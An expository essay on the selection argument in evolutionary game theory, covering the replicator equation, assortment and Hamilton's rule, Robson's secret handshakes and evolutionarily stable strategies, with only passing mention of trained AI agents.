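# Does natural selection favour game-theoretically rational strategies? The selection argument and its application to trained AI agents

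## The argument and the terms it uses

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which what each participant gets depends on what the others do. Its standard predictions assume that players understand the game and choose well, which people, firms and animals often fail to do. The selection argument gives a reason to use the predictions anyway. If strategies that earn more spread and strategies that earn less die out, a population can end up playing as the theory predicts even if none of its members has reasoned about the game. Economists have applied the argument to firms and biologists have applied it to animals. Its general form also applies to AI systems, since training makes rewarded behaviour more frequent.

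Set out in steps, it runs:

1. The members of a population use different strategies.
2. Offspring inherit these strategies, or imitators and newcomers copy them.
3. Strategies with higher payoffs leave more copies.
4. Strategies that perform badly therefore shrink and in the end vanish.
5. What remains is what rational players would have chosen.

The first three lines are assumptions about the population, and the last two are inferences from them. The assumptions are close to the three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin gave in 1970: variation (individuals differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and differential reproduction (some types leave more offspring than others). None of these conditions requires genes, so people can apply the argument to habits, business practices or software. But the third assumption is stronger than Lewontin's third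 condition, which requires only that some types out-reproduce others for any reason. The selection argument needs reproduction to follow the payoffs of the game under study. For example, if traders copy whoever talks loudest, regardless of payoff, Lewontin's conditions hold but the selection argument fails.

The selection argument also needs a source of variation. In *What Have We Learned from Evolutionary Game Theory So Far?*, the economist Weibull (1998) describes an evolutionary model as a pair of processes, selection and mutation. Selection replaces a rational player's choice, and mutation replaces her search through the available strategies. In a market, mutation means experiments, innovations and mistakes. Selection cannot favour the best strategy if that strategy never appears.

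### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

A *strategy* is a rule that specifies what a player will do at every point in a game where they might have to move. It is *pure* if it fixes each action and *mixed* if the player chooses among pure strategies with set probabilities, for example by tossing a coin.

A *payoff* is the number that a game assigns to a player for an outcome. In ordinary game theory, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*, this number represents how the player evaluates the outcome, which may take into account money, the pleasure of winning or a feeling of guilt. In the selection argument, it has to represent *fitness*, the rate at which a type leaves copies of itself. The two can differ. For example, a firm's owner may prefer a quiet life to growth, but if others imitate growing firms, selection will not favour what the owner prefers.

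The best-known example of a game is the Prisoner's Dilemma. According to *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the Princeton mathematician Albert Tucker invented it in 1950, when a psychologist at Stanford asked him to give a seminar on his work. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect, without knowing the other's choice. In each cell below, the row player's payoff comes first.

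| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Defect** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. Against a defector, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defection earns more in both cases, so cooperation is a *strictly dominated strategy*, meaning that it earns less than some other strategy whatever the others do. A *weakly dominated strategy* never earns more than some other strategy and sometimes earns less. If the lone cooperator's payoff rose from 0 to 1, cooperation would be only weakly dominated, because it would tie with defection against a defector but still earn less against a cooperator. The distinction makes little difference to a careful reasoner, who has no reason to play either kind. It matters a good deal for selection, because selection against a weakly dominated strategy weakens as the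 encounters in which that strategy does worse become rare.

Most games have no dominated strategies to eliminate, and the main tool for analysing these games is equilibrium. A *best reply* is a strategy that earns a player the most possible against what the others are doing. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which each is a best reply to the others. It is *strict* if each is the only best reply. In *Equilibrium Points in N-Person Games*, Nash (1950) proved that every game with a finite number of players and strategies has at least one equilibrium, provided that mixed strategies count. Without mixed strategies, some games have no equilibrium. In matching pennies, for example, one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ. Whatever fixed choices the two make, the loser would rather have chosen otherwise, so the only equilibrium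 has each player choosing heads with probability one half.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma the only equilibrium is mutual defection, and it is strict. It gives each player 1 when both could have had 3, so "rational" play does not guarantee a good outcome for the group. Selection also leads to mutual defection. In a large population that meets in random pairs, with nine in ten cooperating, a cooperator gets 2.7 on average and a defector gets 4.6, so defection spreads. Defectors do better at every other mix as well, and as they spread the average payoff falls from near 3 towards 1. Weibull uses this game to show that strategies with higher payoffs can spread while the population's average payoff falls, because each new defector lowers the payoffs of the people they meet.

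### Three meanings of "rational"

The word "rational" in the argument's conclusion can mean at least three things, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

*As-if rationality* is behaviour that matches what a rational player would do, whatever produces it. A second meaning of rationality is *consistent preferences*: the agent can rank any two outcomes, and the ranking does not run in a circle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A). The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Game Theory Too Much and Too Little* criticises a textbook that equates rationality with consistent preferences. A third meaning is *strategic reasoning*, in which the agent thinks about the game, forms beliefs about what the other players will do, knowing that they are forming beliefs about her too, and works out a reply.

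None of these guarantees the others. The economist Reinhard Selten and the biologist Peter Hammerstein, in their contribution to Kuhn and colleagues, treat the strategies of animals and plants as inherited programs of behaviour that involve no deliberation. A plant may put the right share of its growth into roots without reasoning about its neighbours. Someone who always prefers less money to more has consistent preferences but will lose at any game that pays in money. A player can also reason correctly from a wrong guess about her opponent and do worse than one who tossed a coin.

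If the selection argument works, it supports only as-if rationality. It gives no direct reason to think that the survivors have stable preferences or think about their opponents at all, though one may try to add such reasons. The support is also limited to familiar conditions. Weibull imagines an economist defending her models to a sceptical friend. She answers that people behave as if they were as clever as the agents in the model, provided that their environment is stable enough and they know the interaction from experience. The defence fails without that proviso, because a rule that selection has refined in one game may do well or badly in a game the population has never met.

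### What players would have to know

An older defence of equilibrium, which John Nash gave in his 1950 doctoral thesis, relies on strategic reasoning. Suppose there is exactly one rational prediction of how a game will go, and the players can work it out. If knowing the prediction gave some player a reason to depart from it, the prediction would defeat itself. So each player's predicted strategy must be a best reply to the others' strategies, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Kuhn and colleagues report that Nash described this reading as "quite strongly a rationalistic and idealizing interpretation".

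How much the players must know depends on how much of the theory one wants to justify. A player needs to know only her own payoffs to avoid a strictly dominated strategy. But once she eliminates her opponent's dominated strategies, another of her own often becomes dominated. To rule that one out, she must also know the opponent's payoffs and know that the opponent is rational. Another round of elimination requires her to know that the opponent knows this about her, and each further round adds another level of knowledge. Equilibrium requires more than this knowledge, because she must also have correct expectations about what the other players will do.

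An example from Mailath (1997), in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?*, shows why correct expectations are the hard part. Each member of a team chooses high or low effort, and the laziest member determines what the team produces. Low effort earns a worker 3 whatever the others do. High effort earns 5 if everybody else also chooses it, and 0 otherwise. Everyone choosing high effort is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone choosing low effort. Suppose Bruce chooses high effort because he expects the others to, while Sheila chooses low effort because she expects the others to do the same. Each has chosen the best reply to their own beliefs, and Bruce's choice would remain best as long as he put the chance that anyone else chooses low effort below 0.4. Yet their choices together are not an equilibrium, and better reasoning by either of them would not have made them one. Banerjee, Weibull and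 Binmore (1996), in *Evolution and Rationality*, make the general point that even if everybody is rational, everybody knows it, and so on without end, equilibrium does not follow unless the players' beliefs about each other are also coordinated.

The game theorists Robert Aumann and Adam Brandenburger later worked out conditions on knowledge that do suffice for equilibrium. The players must know what each of them expects the others to do. Mailath finds this hardly an improvement on assuming equilibrium outright, which seems right, at least for strangers who meet once. Players may also coordinate their expectations by talking beforehand, or because one way of playing is obvious to all of them, as stopping at a red light is. These methods work in some cases, but they do not cover a wage dispute where each side prefers a different equilibrium.

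The selection argument replaces these requirements about what players know with requirements about the population's history. The players need not know the payoffs, their opponents or even that they are in a game, but they must play it, or something very like it, many times. Their behaviour must also vary enough, and successful behaviour must be copied. Mailath adds that the players in such models are naive, in that they ignore how their own behaviour affects what opponents do later and do not consider that their opponents are adjusting too. This simplification is sensible for one driver among a million, but less so for two firms that have watched each other for decades.

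### From Nash's thesis to the "as if" approach

The idea of equilibrium without reasoning is as old as Nash equilibrium. Nash's thesis gives a second interpretation of equilibrium, which he called "mass action". He imagined a population of participants for each position in the game (all the buyers and all the sellers, say), with one member of each population drawn at random to play each round. The participants don't need to know the game's structure or be able to reason about it, but they do gather evidence on how well each pure strategy performs. A mixed strategy can then be read naturally as the fractions of a population that use each pure strategy, so no individual has to randomise.

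In Nash's derivation, as Kuhn and colleagues reproduce it, participants learn from experience what each pure strategy earns against the average behaviour of the other populations. They then use only the strategies that earn the most. So every strategy in use is a best reply to the average behaviour of the others, and the averages form an equilibrium. Nash assumed at the outset that each strategy had "a stable average frequency", and he did not explain how a population reaches that stable state. In some games, populations of learners or breeders do not settle into one.

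The thesis remained unpublished and this part of it was largely unknown for decades, so others arrived at similar ideas without it. The economist Armen Alchian published *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* in the same year, 1950. He thought firms face too much uncertainty to literally maximise profit. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, summarise his view as being that the market "adopts" the firms that happen to suit it, and that economists can model these firms as if they were maximisers. In his most extreme case, firms act at random and without foresight, and those whose actions happen to be profitable still survive.

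But Alchian's test for survival was modest. He wrote that "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability", a passage quoted at the head of the discussion in the Fraser Institute's *Do Firms Need to Maximize for the Model to Fit?* (2023). In 1953 Milton Friedman made the stronger claim that only firms that maximise profit survive in the long run. The two claims coincide only where competition is so tight that anything short of the maximum means a loss. If its rivals are also inefficient, an inefficient firm can stay in profit indefinitely and so pass Alchian's test. Levallois (2009), in *One analogy can hide another*, observes that Alchian's paper is admired both by evolutionary economists, who look for an alternative to maximisation, and by mainstream economists, who find in it a defence of maximisation. This may be because the paper can be read with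 either emphasis.

Friedman also had an easier case than the one at issue here. He was thinking of firms that respond to a market, where the best action does not depend on what any particular rival does. In a game, selection changes the mix of strategies in the population, and the best reply changes with it.

Biologists took up games in earnest after 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, which, once common, earns more than any rare alternative that enters the population. Selten and Hammerstein recall that the two did not at first realise how close this was to Nash's equilibrium concept. Game theorists of the time thought of a mixed strategy as deliberate randomising, which is implausible for animals such as dung flies. Biologists naturally saw it as a mixture of types in a population, much as Nash had in his little-read thesis.

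Economists then adopted the biologists' mathematics and began to ask when the "as if" defence is true. Weibull (1994), in *The 'as if' Approach to Game Theory*, gave the programme its name and a first assessment, with three positive results and four potential obstacles to their general validity. The results and difficulties in his 1998 survey give a good idea of what these are.

Three results support the selection argument. Under the replicator equation, the standard model of selection, a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population average, and strictly dominated strategies die out. If a population starts with every strategy present and settles into a steady state, that state is a Nash equilibrium. Any state that a population stays close to after small disturbances is also a Nash equilibrium. Both equilibrium results hold for a much wider class of selection processes.

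However, some populations never settle into an equilibrium. Under some selection processes other than the replicator equation, even a strictly dominated strategy can survive forever. Under the replicator equation itself, weakly dominated strategies can persist, including empty threats that a rational opponent would not believe. Where a game has several strict equilibria, as in Mailath's example of a team of workers, each withstands small disturbances, so the population's starting point determines which one it reaches. Such findings did not trouble Weibull, who wrote that the aim was never to justify the conventional predictions and that non-equilibrium behaviour was a perfectly acceptable answer.

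## How payoffs become growth

The selection argument depends on payoffs turning into copies of strategies, and the replicator equation describes one way this can happen. Weibull credits it to the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker, who published it in 1978. They imagined a large population whose members meet in random pairs to play a game. Each member always plays the one pure strategy it inherited from its single parent, and payoffs are measured in offspring.

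The equation follows from ordinary exponential growth. Let nᵢ be the number of players who use strategy i, and uᵢ what they currently earn on average. If each of them produces uᵢ offspring per unit of time, and all the offspring use strategy i too, then

dnᵢ/dt = uᵢnᵢ

Money grows in the same way at compound interest, except that here the rate uᵢ changes as the mix of strategies changes. The whole population, of size n, grows at the average payoff ū, in which each strategy counts according to how common it is. Now take the share of the population that uses strategy i, xᵢ = nᵢ/n. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom, so the share grows at the rate uᵢ − ū:

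dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ(uᵢ − ū)

This is the replicator equation. A strategy that earns more than the average gains share, and one that earns less loses share, even if the number of players using it is still rising. Adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the equation unchanged, because uᵢ and ū rise together. Doubling every payoff makes the shares change twice as fast along the same path. A strategy with a share of zero stays at zero, so the equation describes selection without mutation.

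Weibull points out that the best reply to the current mix of strategies has the highest growth rate, and the second-best reply has the second-highest. Selection resembles choice in this respect, but a rational player would switch to the best reply at once. In the replicator equation, a rare best reply takes time to become common, and by then it may no longer be the best reply.

### What the derivation assumes

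The derivation assumes that:

- payoffs measure reproduction;
- offspring copy one parent;
- the population is very large;
- players meet at random.

Strategies can reproduce through imitation as well as through biological offspring. Weibull describes a model of imitation by the economists John Gale, Ken Binmore and Larry Samuelson. Each player has an aspiration level, the lowest payoff she will settle for. Occasionally, a small random sample of players compare their current payoffs with their aspirations, and anyone who falls short copies the strategy of a randomly chosen member of the population. If aspirations are spread evenly over all the possible payoffs, the chance that a player abandons her strategy falls linearly as its payoff rises. Low-earning strategies therefore lose a larger fraction of their users, while every strategy gains new users in proportion to its share of the population.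 The replicator equation approximates this process over any limited period. Players only have to give up strategies that disappoint them, without looking for the best strategy or comparing one strategy with another.

The match with the equation depends on how aspirations are distributed. If they bunched around one value, players would abandon strategies with payoffs just below that value much more often than strategies with payoffs just above it. Differences among payoffs well below the value, or among payoffs well above it, would matter little. Better strategies might still spread, but not at the rates the equation gives. Average payoffs can also be the wrong measure of growth when good and bad years affect everyone who uses a strategy at once, because risk then matters too.

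In a population of millions, luck in who meets whom averages out, so a strategy's actual growth stays close to its expected growth. But in a population of ten, one accident can permanently remove a good strategy.

Sexual inheritance breaks the assumption that offspring copy one parent, and it can keep a population from the best strategy even when no game is involved. Sickle-cell disease is the usual example. Everyone carries two copies of the relevant gene, one from each parent. People with one normal copy and one sickle copy have some protection against severe malaria, while people with two sickle copies have the disease. Where malaria is common, the mixed type does best. But if everyone were of the mixed type, on average only half of their children would be, while a quarter would have two normal copies and a quarter would have two sickle copies. Suppose, for illustration, that children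 with two normal copies are 90% as likely as mixed children to survive and reproduce, and children with two sickle copies are 20% as likely. The sickle version then settles at one in nine of all copies of the gene, and only about a fifth of newborns are of the mixed type. Selection has stopped changing the population, yet most of its members do not have the type that a chooser would pick. Clones and imitators don't have this problem, because they copy a whole strategy from a single individual.

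### Why the average payoff can fall

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the average payoff falls as defectors replace cooperators, and the replicator equation gives the rate of replacement. When 90% of the population cooperates, cooperators earn 2.7 each and defectors earn 4.6, so the average is 0.9 × 2.7 + 0.1 × 4.6 = 2.89. Defectors earn 1.71 more than the average. Multiplying this by their share of the population gives the rate at which that share rises, 0.1 × 1.71 = 0.171 per unit of time. The cooperators' share falls at the same rate.

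These rates change as defection spreads. Solving the equation shows that cooperators fall from 90% of the population to 10% in about three units of time. If x is the share of cooperators, the average payoff is 1 + 3x − x², which falls from 3 to 1 as x falls from 1 to 0. With 10% cooperators, it is 1.29.

The loss arises because a defector gains less than the players it meets lose. When 90% of the population cooperate, a defector who replaces a cooperator earns 1.9 more than that cooperator did. But the players who meet the defector lose a cooperating partner, which lowers a cooperator's payoff by 3 and a defector's by 4, or 3.1 on average. The population's total payoff therefore falls by 1.2. Under the replicator equation, defection still spreads because the 1.9 gain goes to defectors. The 3.1 loss falls on whoever they happen to meet, so it doesn't hold back defection in particular.

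The population's average payoff does rise over time in games where the two players always receive equal payoffs, so that whatever helps one helps the other just as much. Weibull cites a 1983 proof of this. But the average may not reach the highest possible level. Suppose two players earn 2 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing if they choose differently. If 20% of the population start with A, an A player earns 0.4 on average and a B player earns 0.8. B takes over, and the average payoff rises from 0.72 to 1, although it would be 2 if everyone chose A.

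### When players meet their own type

All of this assumed that individuals meet at random, but in real populations they often don't. Seeds fall close to the parent plant, and people tend to deal with people like themselves. The growth equation still holds without random meeting, because that assumption is used only to calculate each strategy's payoff. But the payoffs can change enough to reverse the result.

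Suppose that a player meets her own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Meeting one's own type more often than chance would predict is called *assortment*. A rare cooperator in a population of defectors meets another cooperator with probability about r, and earns 3r on average. The defectors around her almost always meet each other and earn 1. So cooperation can invade when 3r is greater than 1, or equivalently when r is greater than 1/3.

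A rare defector among cooperators meets another defector with probability r, earning 1, and a cooperator the rest of the time, earning 5. Its average payoff is therefore 5 − 4r, while the cooperators earn 3. So cooperation resists defectors when 5 − 4r is less than 3, or when r exceeds 1/2.

| r | A rare cooperator earns (defectors earn 1) | A rare defector earns (cooperators earn 3) | Where the population ends up |
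|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 4.2 | All defect |
| 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.4 | One third cooperate |
| 0.6 | 1.8 | 2.6 | All cooperate |

Between 1/3 and 1/2, each strategy does better than the other when it is rare, so the two end up coexisting. Above 1/2, cooperation takes over from any starting mix that contains cooperators. The payoff table has not changed, so cooperation is still strictly dominated, and a cooperator would earn more from any given meeting by defecting. The result that strictly dominated strategies die out under the replicator equation therefore depends on individuals meeting at random.

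### Hamilton's rule

Biologists know this reasoning best from work on help between relatives. In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton proposed that a gene for helping others can spread if rb is greater than c, where c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is how closely the two are related (one half for full siblings, one eighth for cousins).

*Altruism, Inclusive Fitness, and "The Logic of Decision"* (Skyrms 2002) derives the rule from the odds of meeting each type. Suppose that cooperating lowers the cooperator's own payoff by c and raises the partner's by b, whatever the partner does. If both types had the same chance of meeting a cooperator, cooperators would earn c less than defectors on average. To make up for this, cooperators must meet other cooperators more often than defectors do. Let R be a cooperator's probability of meeting a cooperator minus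 a defector's. Cooperators then receive Rb more help than defectors on average, so they earn more than defectors when Rb is greater than c. In the model above, R equals r.

The Prisoner's Dilemma in the table had two thresholds because its costs and benefits are not constant. When defectors are common, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 (from 1 to 0), and meeting a cooperator raises a cooperator's payoff by 3 (from 0 to 3), so the rule gives r greater than 1/3. When cooperators are common, defecting raises a player's payoff by 2 (from 3 to 5), and meeting another defector lowers a defector's payoff by 4 (from 5 to 1), so the rule gives r greater than 2/4. If the payoff for defecting against a cooperator were 4 instead of 5, cooperating would always lower a player's own payoff by 1 and raise the partner's by 3, so there would be a single threshold at 1/3.

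Kinship is only one way to get assortment, and only R matters, however the assortment arises. Hamilton wrote, in a passage that Skyrms quotes, that it makes no difference whether altruists settle together because they are related, because they recognise one another, or because the gene that makes them altruists also affects where they like to live.

People easily misapply the rule. In 1971 Hamilton suggested testing strategies in games between relatives by adding to each player's payoff a fraction of her partner's payoff, equal to their relatedness, and seeing which strategy does better. Skyrms tries this on a Prisoner's Dilemma between clones. Mutual defection gives 2 each, mutual cooperation gives 3 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator gets 7 while the cooperator gets 1. After the addition, mutual defection is worth 4, mutual cooperation 6, and either side of a mixed pair 8. By these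 totals, each strategy does best when it is rare, so the population should end up mixed. But if clones always meet clones, there are no mixed pairs, so cooperators earn 3, defectors earn 2, and cooperation wins. Skyrms traces the error to multiplying relatedness by whole payoffs when the correct calculation uses differences between payoffs.

### Does selection follow the rule of a rational chooser?

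Skyrms, in *Darwin Meets the Logic of Decision* (1994), interprets selection under correlation as matching one theory of rational choice and departing from another. On this reading, a strictly dominated strategy can take over without selection departing from rationality altogether.

The two theories differ over which probabilities a chooser should use. In *The Logic of Decision*, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey valued an act by the outcomes one should expect given that one performs it. If cooperators mostly meet cooperators, my cooperating is evidence that my partner will cooperate too, and this counts in favour of cooperating. Causal decision theorists object that my choice is only evidence of what my partner will do and cannot affect it. They conclude that I should hold the chance that she cooperates fixed while I compare my options, in which case defection always earns more.

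Selection follows Jeffrey's calculation. A type's growth depends on what its members actually earn, which depends on whom they meet. When r = 0.6 and half the population cooperates, a cooperator meets another cooperator 80% of the time and earns 2.4 on average. A defector meets a cooperator 20% of the time and earns 1.8, so cooperation spreads. But a single cooperator who defected against the same partners would have earned 4.2 on average. The causal reasoner's comparison of 2.4 with 4.2 is also correct, but selection responds to the difference between 2.4 and 1.8.

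When meetings are random, being a cooperator is no evidence about one's partner, so the two calculations agree. Most writers can therefore refer to "the" rational strategy without saying which theory they mean. Skyrms also extends evolutionarily stable strategies to correlated meetings by calculating each type's payoff from the partners it actually meets.

Biologists often predict which trait will evolve by asking which trait a rational agent would choose if she wanted to maximise her fitness. In *Three Differences between Deliberation and Evolution* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober argued that this shortcut fails in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The rational agent defects, because defection is better whatever the other player does, but evolution can produce cooperation if cooperators are sufficiently more likely than defectors to meet cooperators. Sober drew another contrast from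 repeated play, where players can respond to each other's earlier moves.

Sober saw that the first contrast depends on the disputed premise that a rational agent never chooses a dominated act. Someone who accepts Jeffrey's theory can reject that premise where acts are correlated, and her choice will then match what evolves. This reply successfully defends the shortcut, because a biologist who imagines the right kind of chooser will get the right prediction. It gives weaker support to the selection argument, which was supposed to justify the predictions of game theorists, most of whom hold that a rational player avoids strictly dominated strategies.

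A second reply keeps the causal theory but applies it to the choice of a type instead of a single act. Suppose a player could choose her type before anyone is matched, and matching then depended on type, say because cooperators recognise each other. Choosing to be a cooperator would cause her to meet more cooperators, so with r above 1/2 a causal reasoner would choose cooperation as well. On this view selection and causal reasoning never disagreed, because selection acts on types and the usual dilemma concerns a single act after matching. But the reply does not cover every source of correlation. Two siblings may be alike because they inherited the same gene from a parent. If one could change her type, the other would stay the same, and a causal reasoner choosing for herself alone would still defect.

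One can also keep the causal theory and change what the player wants. In the simple case where cooperating always costs c and gives b, an agent who cares about her partner's fitness R times as much as about her own cooperates exactly when Rb is greater than c, because she counts the help she gives. Skyrms shows that this has to agree with counting the help that cooperators receive, since the average cooperator gives other cooperators as much as she gets from them. So selection can produce behaviour that looks like the rational pursuit of a partly unselfish goal. This preserves as-if rationality, but an observer has to know the pattern of meetings before she can say what goal the agent appears to pursue, and Hamilton's test on clones shows how easily the calculation goes wrong when costs and benefits vary.

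None of these replies shows that a person deciding what to do ought to follow Jeffrey. A cooperator in Skyrms's population may do well only because her type tends to meet other cooperators. If she can defect this once without changing whom she meets, the growth of her type gives her no reason not to. The selection result shows which types spread, but the two theories disagree about what an individual should choose. Likewise, when a learner's environment predicts what it will do, the success of a behaviour may not show that the learner should choose it.

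### Secret handshakes and imposters

So far the modeller has picked the value of r, but that value needs explaining. Limited movement and kinship are one explanation. Another is recognition, which can raise or lower r because everyone in a Prisoner's Dilemma does better with a cooperating partner. If cooperators can refuse to deal with defectors, they end up with each other. If they cannot refuse, defectors who recognise them can seek them out, and cooperators may meet each other less often than they would by chance.

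In *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990), the economist Arthur Robson described how recognition could arise in a population that lacks it. In a population of defectors, everyone earns 1. A few mutants then appear that give a signal, the "secret handshake" of Robson's subtitle, which doesn't reduce their payoff. They cooperate with anyone who gives the same signal and defect against everyone else. They earn 1 against ordinary defectors, as the defectors do, and 3 with each other. If they make up 1% of the population, they earn 1.02 on average, and their advantage grows as they spread. The mutants meet partners at random, but their behaviour is assorted because they cooperate only with each other.

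The handshake works only while those who give the signal also cooperate. Once handshakers are common, an imposter that gives the signal and then defects earns 5 against them, while they earn 3 with each other. Imposters therefore spread until everyone gives the signal and nobody cooperates. Robson concludes that a population can temporarily reach the better outcome in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma but cannot keep it.

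The handshake only postpones defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma, but it can move a population out of an inferior equilibrium and keep it out in games where imposters gain nothing by cheating. In the earlier game, players get 2 for matching on A and 1 for matching on B. If the whole population is stuck on B, handshakers who play A with each other and B with everyone else will spread. An imposter who gives the signal and plays B gets nothing against them, so imposters do not spread and the population keeps the better outcome.

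But the postponement can happen repeatedly. In *Cooperation, Secret Handshakes, and Imitation in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, Wiseman and Yilankaya study a version in which sending the signal lowers the sender's payoff. Handshakers must at first be common enough for the gains from cooperating to make up for this loss, but the same loss later lets cooperation return. When imposters have taken over and everyone defects, defectors who don't send the signal do better than those who do, so the signal disappears. New mutants can then use it to find each other. Wiseman and Yilankaya show that even as the probability of mutation shrinks towards zero, the population spends a positive fraction of the time cooperating. A strategy that a rational player would never use can therefore keep coming back, though it never becomes permanent.

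Players' ability to recognise their opponents also affects which ways of reasoning survive. *Evolutionary stability of Kantian optimization* compares players who choose best replies with "Kantian" players, who choose the action they would want everyone to take. The Kantians have the advantage if they can tell whom they are playing against, but otherwise selection favours the players who choose best replies.

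## Resistance to invasion in large and small populations

A population that has stopped changing may not stay that way. Sooner or later a few members will adopt a different strategy, and whether it spreads depends on whether they get higher payoffs than everyone else. Maynard Smith and Price based the *evolutionarily stable strategy* (ESS) on this test.

Weibull defines an ESS using a large population in which everyone plays some strategy x, pure or mixed, until a small share ε switches to another strategy y. Players still meet at random. Strategy x is an ESS if, for every possible y, the x players earn more than the y players whenever ε is small enough. The share below which the y players earn less is the *invasion barrier*, and it can differ for each y. In the earlier game, two players earn 2 each for matching on A, 1 each for matching on B and nothing otherwise. If a share ε of a population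 of B players switches to A, the A players earn 2ε on average and the B players earn 1 − ε, so the barrier against A is one third.

Let u(x, y) be the average payoff to someone who plays x against someone who plays y. Since every player meets an x player with probability 1 − ε and a y player with probability ε, the x players lead the mutants by

(1 − ε)[u(x, x) − u(y, x)] + ε[u(x, y) − u(y, y)]

The first bracket compares how the two strategies do against x, and the second compares how they do against y. Maynard Smith and Price's original definition has one condition for each:

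- **Equilibrium condition:** no strategy earns more against x than x itself does, so u(x, x) ≥ u(y, x) for every y.
- **Stability condition:** if some other y does equally well against x, then x earns more against y than y does, so u(x, y) > u(y, y).

The two definitions agree because, when ε is small enough, the sign of the first bracket determines whether x does better than the mutants, unless that bracket is exactly zero. If it is positive, x does better. If it is negative, the mutants do better, so x must be a best reply to itself to resist invasion. If it is zero, only the second bracket remains, and x does better exactly when the stability condition holds.

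### Hawks and Doves

The standard example is a contest between two animals over a prize, here worth 2. A Hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt. A Dove makes a show of fighting but retreats if the other attacks. When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of winning the prize or suffering an injury worth −4, so each gets (2 − 4)/2 = −1 on average. Two Doves get 1 each on average.

| Payoff to the row player | Other plays Hawk | Other plays Dove |
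|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | −1 | 2 |
| **Dove** | 0 | 1 |

Neither pure strategy is an ESS. A lone Hawk among Doves earns 2 while the Doves earn 1, and a lone Dove among Hawks earns 0 while the Hawks earn −1. If a share p of the population plays Hawk, Hawks earn 2 − 3p and Doves earn 1 − p. These are equal when p is one half, and everyone then earns 0.5. Hawks earn less than Doves when p is above one half and more when it is below, so selection returns the population to an even mixture. Everyone would earn 1 if all played Dove, but selection does not keep the population there.

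Now apply the two conditions to the mixed strategy that plays Hawk half the time. Every strategy earns 0.5 against it, so the equilibrium condition holds, but with ties, and the stability condition has to settle the matter. Consider a mutant that plays Hawk with probability q. Against this mutant, Hawk earns 1 − 2q more than Dove. The half-and-half strategy plays Hawk ½ − q more often than the mutant does, so it earns

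(½ − q)(1 − 2q) = 2(½ − q)²

more than the mutant earns against its own kind. This is positive for every q except one half. Against mutants that rarely fight, it pays to fight more than they do, and against mutants that fight too often, it pays to fight less.

In a large population, selection keeps Hawk play at one half whether individuals randomise or half are lifelong Hawks and half lifelong Doves. *The Evolution of Strategy Variation* simulates finite populations to see which version evolves, and finds that a population in which everybody plays the mixed strategy is generally much less likely to evolve than earlier work had reported. A stable mix of Hawk and Dove play is therefore poor evidence that any individual randomises.

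### How stability relates to rational play

An ESS has to pass a stricter test than a Nash equilibrium, though a weaker one than a strict equilibrium.

If both players using x is a strict equilibrium, then every other strategy earns less against x than x does, so x is an ESS. Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma is an example. But an ESS does not always form a strict equilibrium. The half-and-half mixture in Hawk-Dove is an ESS, even though every other strategy earns as much against the mixture as the mixture itself does.

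Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium strategy, because the equilibrium condition requires an ESS x to be a best reply to itself. An ESS also cannot be weakly dominated. If some strategy y never earned less than x and sometimes earned more, y would do at least as well as x against x. The equilibrium condition rules out y doing better, so the two would tie. The stability condition would then require x to do better than y against y, which is impossible if y never earns less than x.

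Suppose two A players earn 1 each, two B players earn 1 each, and when the types meet, A earns 0 and B earns 1. Everyone playing A is a Nash equilibrium, because a player who switches to B gains nothing. But if 5% of the population play B, they earn 1 while the A players earn 0.95 on average. The stability condition therefore excludes A. A careful reasoner who thought her opponent might conceivably play B would also reject A.

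A Nash equilibrium strategy that is not weakly dominated can still fail to be an ESS. Suppose a win in Rock-Paper-Scissors scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each move with probability one third. Every strategy scores 0 against this mixture, so mutants who always play Rock do as well against it as it does against itself. To be an ESS, the mixture would then have to score more against the mutants than they score against each other, but both scores are 0. No other strategy is a best reply to itself, so the game has no ESS, and populations playing it may cycle.

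An ESS is therefore somewhat stronger than the selection argument requires, because it is a best reply to the population and also avoids weakly dominated strategies. But Rock-Paper-Scissors has no ESS, so a theory that predicts only ESSs makes no prediction for it, even though the game has an equilibrium that a rational player could play.

### What the invasion test leaves out

Weibull notes that the test starts with a population already playing x and does not explain how the population came to play it. The test therefore cannot show whether a population will come to play A or B in the matching game, since both are ESSs.

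The test also considers one kind of mutant at a time, assuming that mutations are rare enough for the population to recover between them. *Evolution and Walrasian Behavior in Market Games* describes trading games where this assumption matters. A market can stay closed because nobody brings goods to it, and this can be a strict equilibrium. A lone seller would find no buyers, but a few mutants who all start to trade can open the market and make people better off. The paper therefore proposes a stronger kind of ESS for finite populations, one that must withstand several mutations at once.

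A further difficulty arises when players occupy different roles, such as buyer and seller, and each role has its own population. A mutant buyer then never meets another mutant buyer. The half-and-half mixture in Hawk-Dove is stable only because mutants do badly against each other, so it is no longer stable in this setting. Weibull reports that stability in such games essentially requires a strict equilibrium. In Hawk-Dove, this means one population plays Hawk and the other plays Dove.

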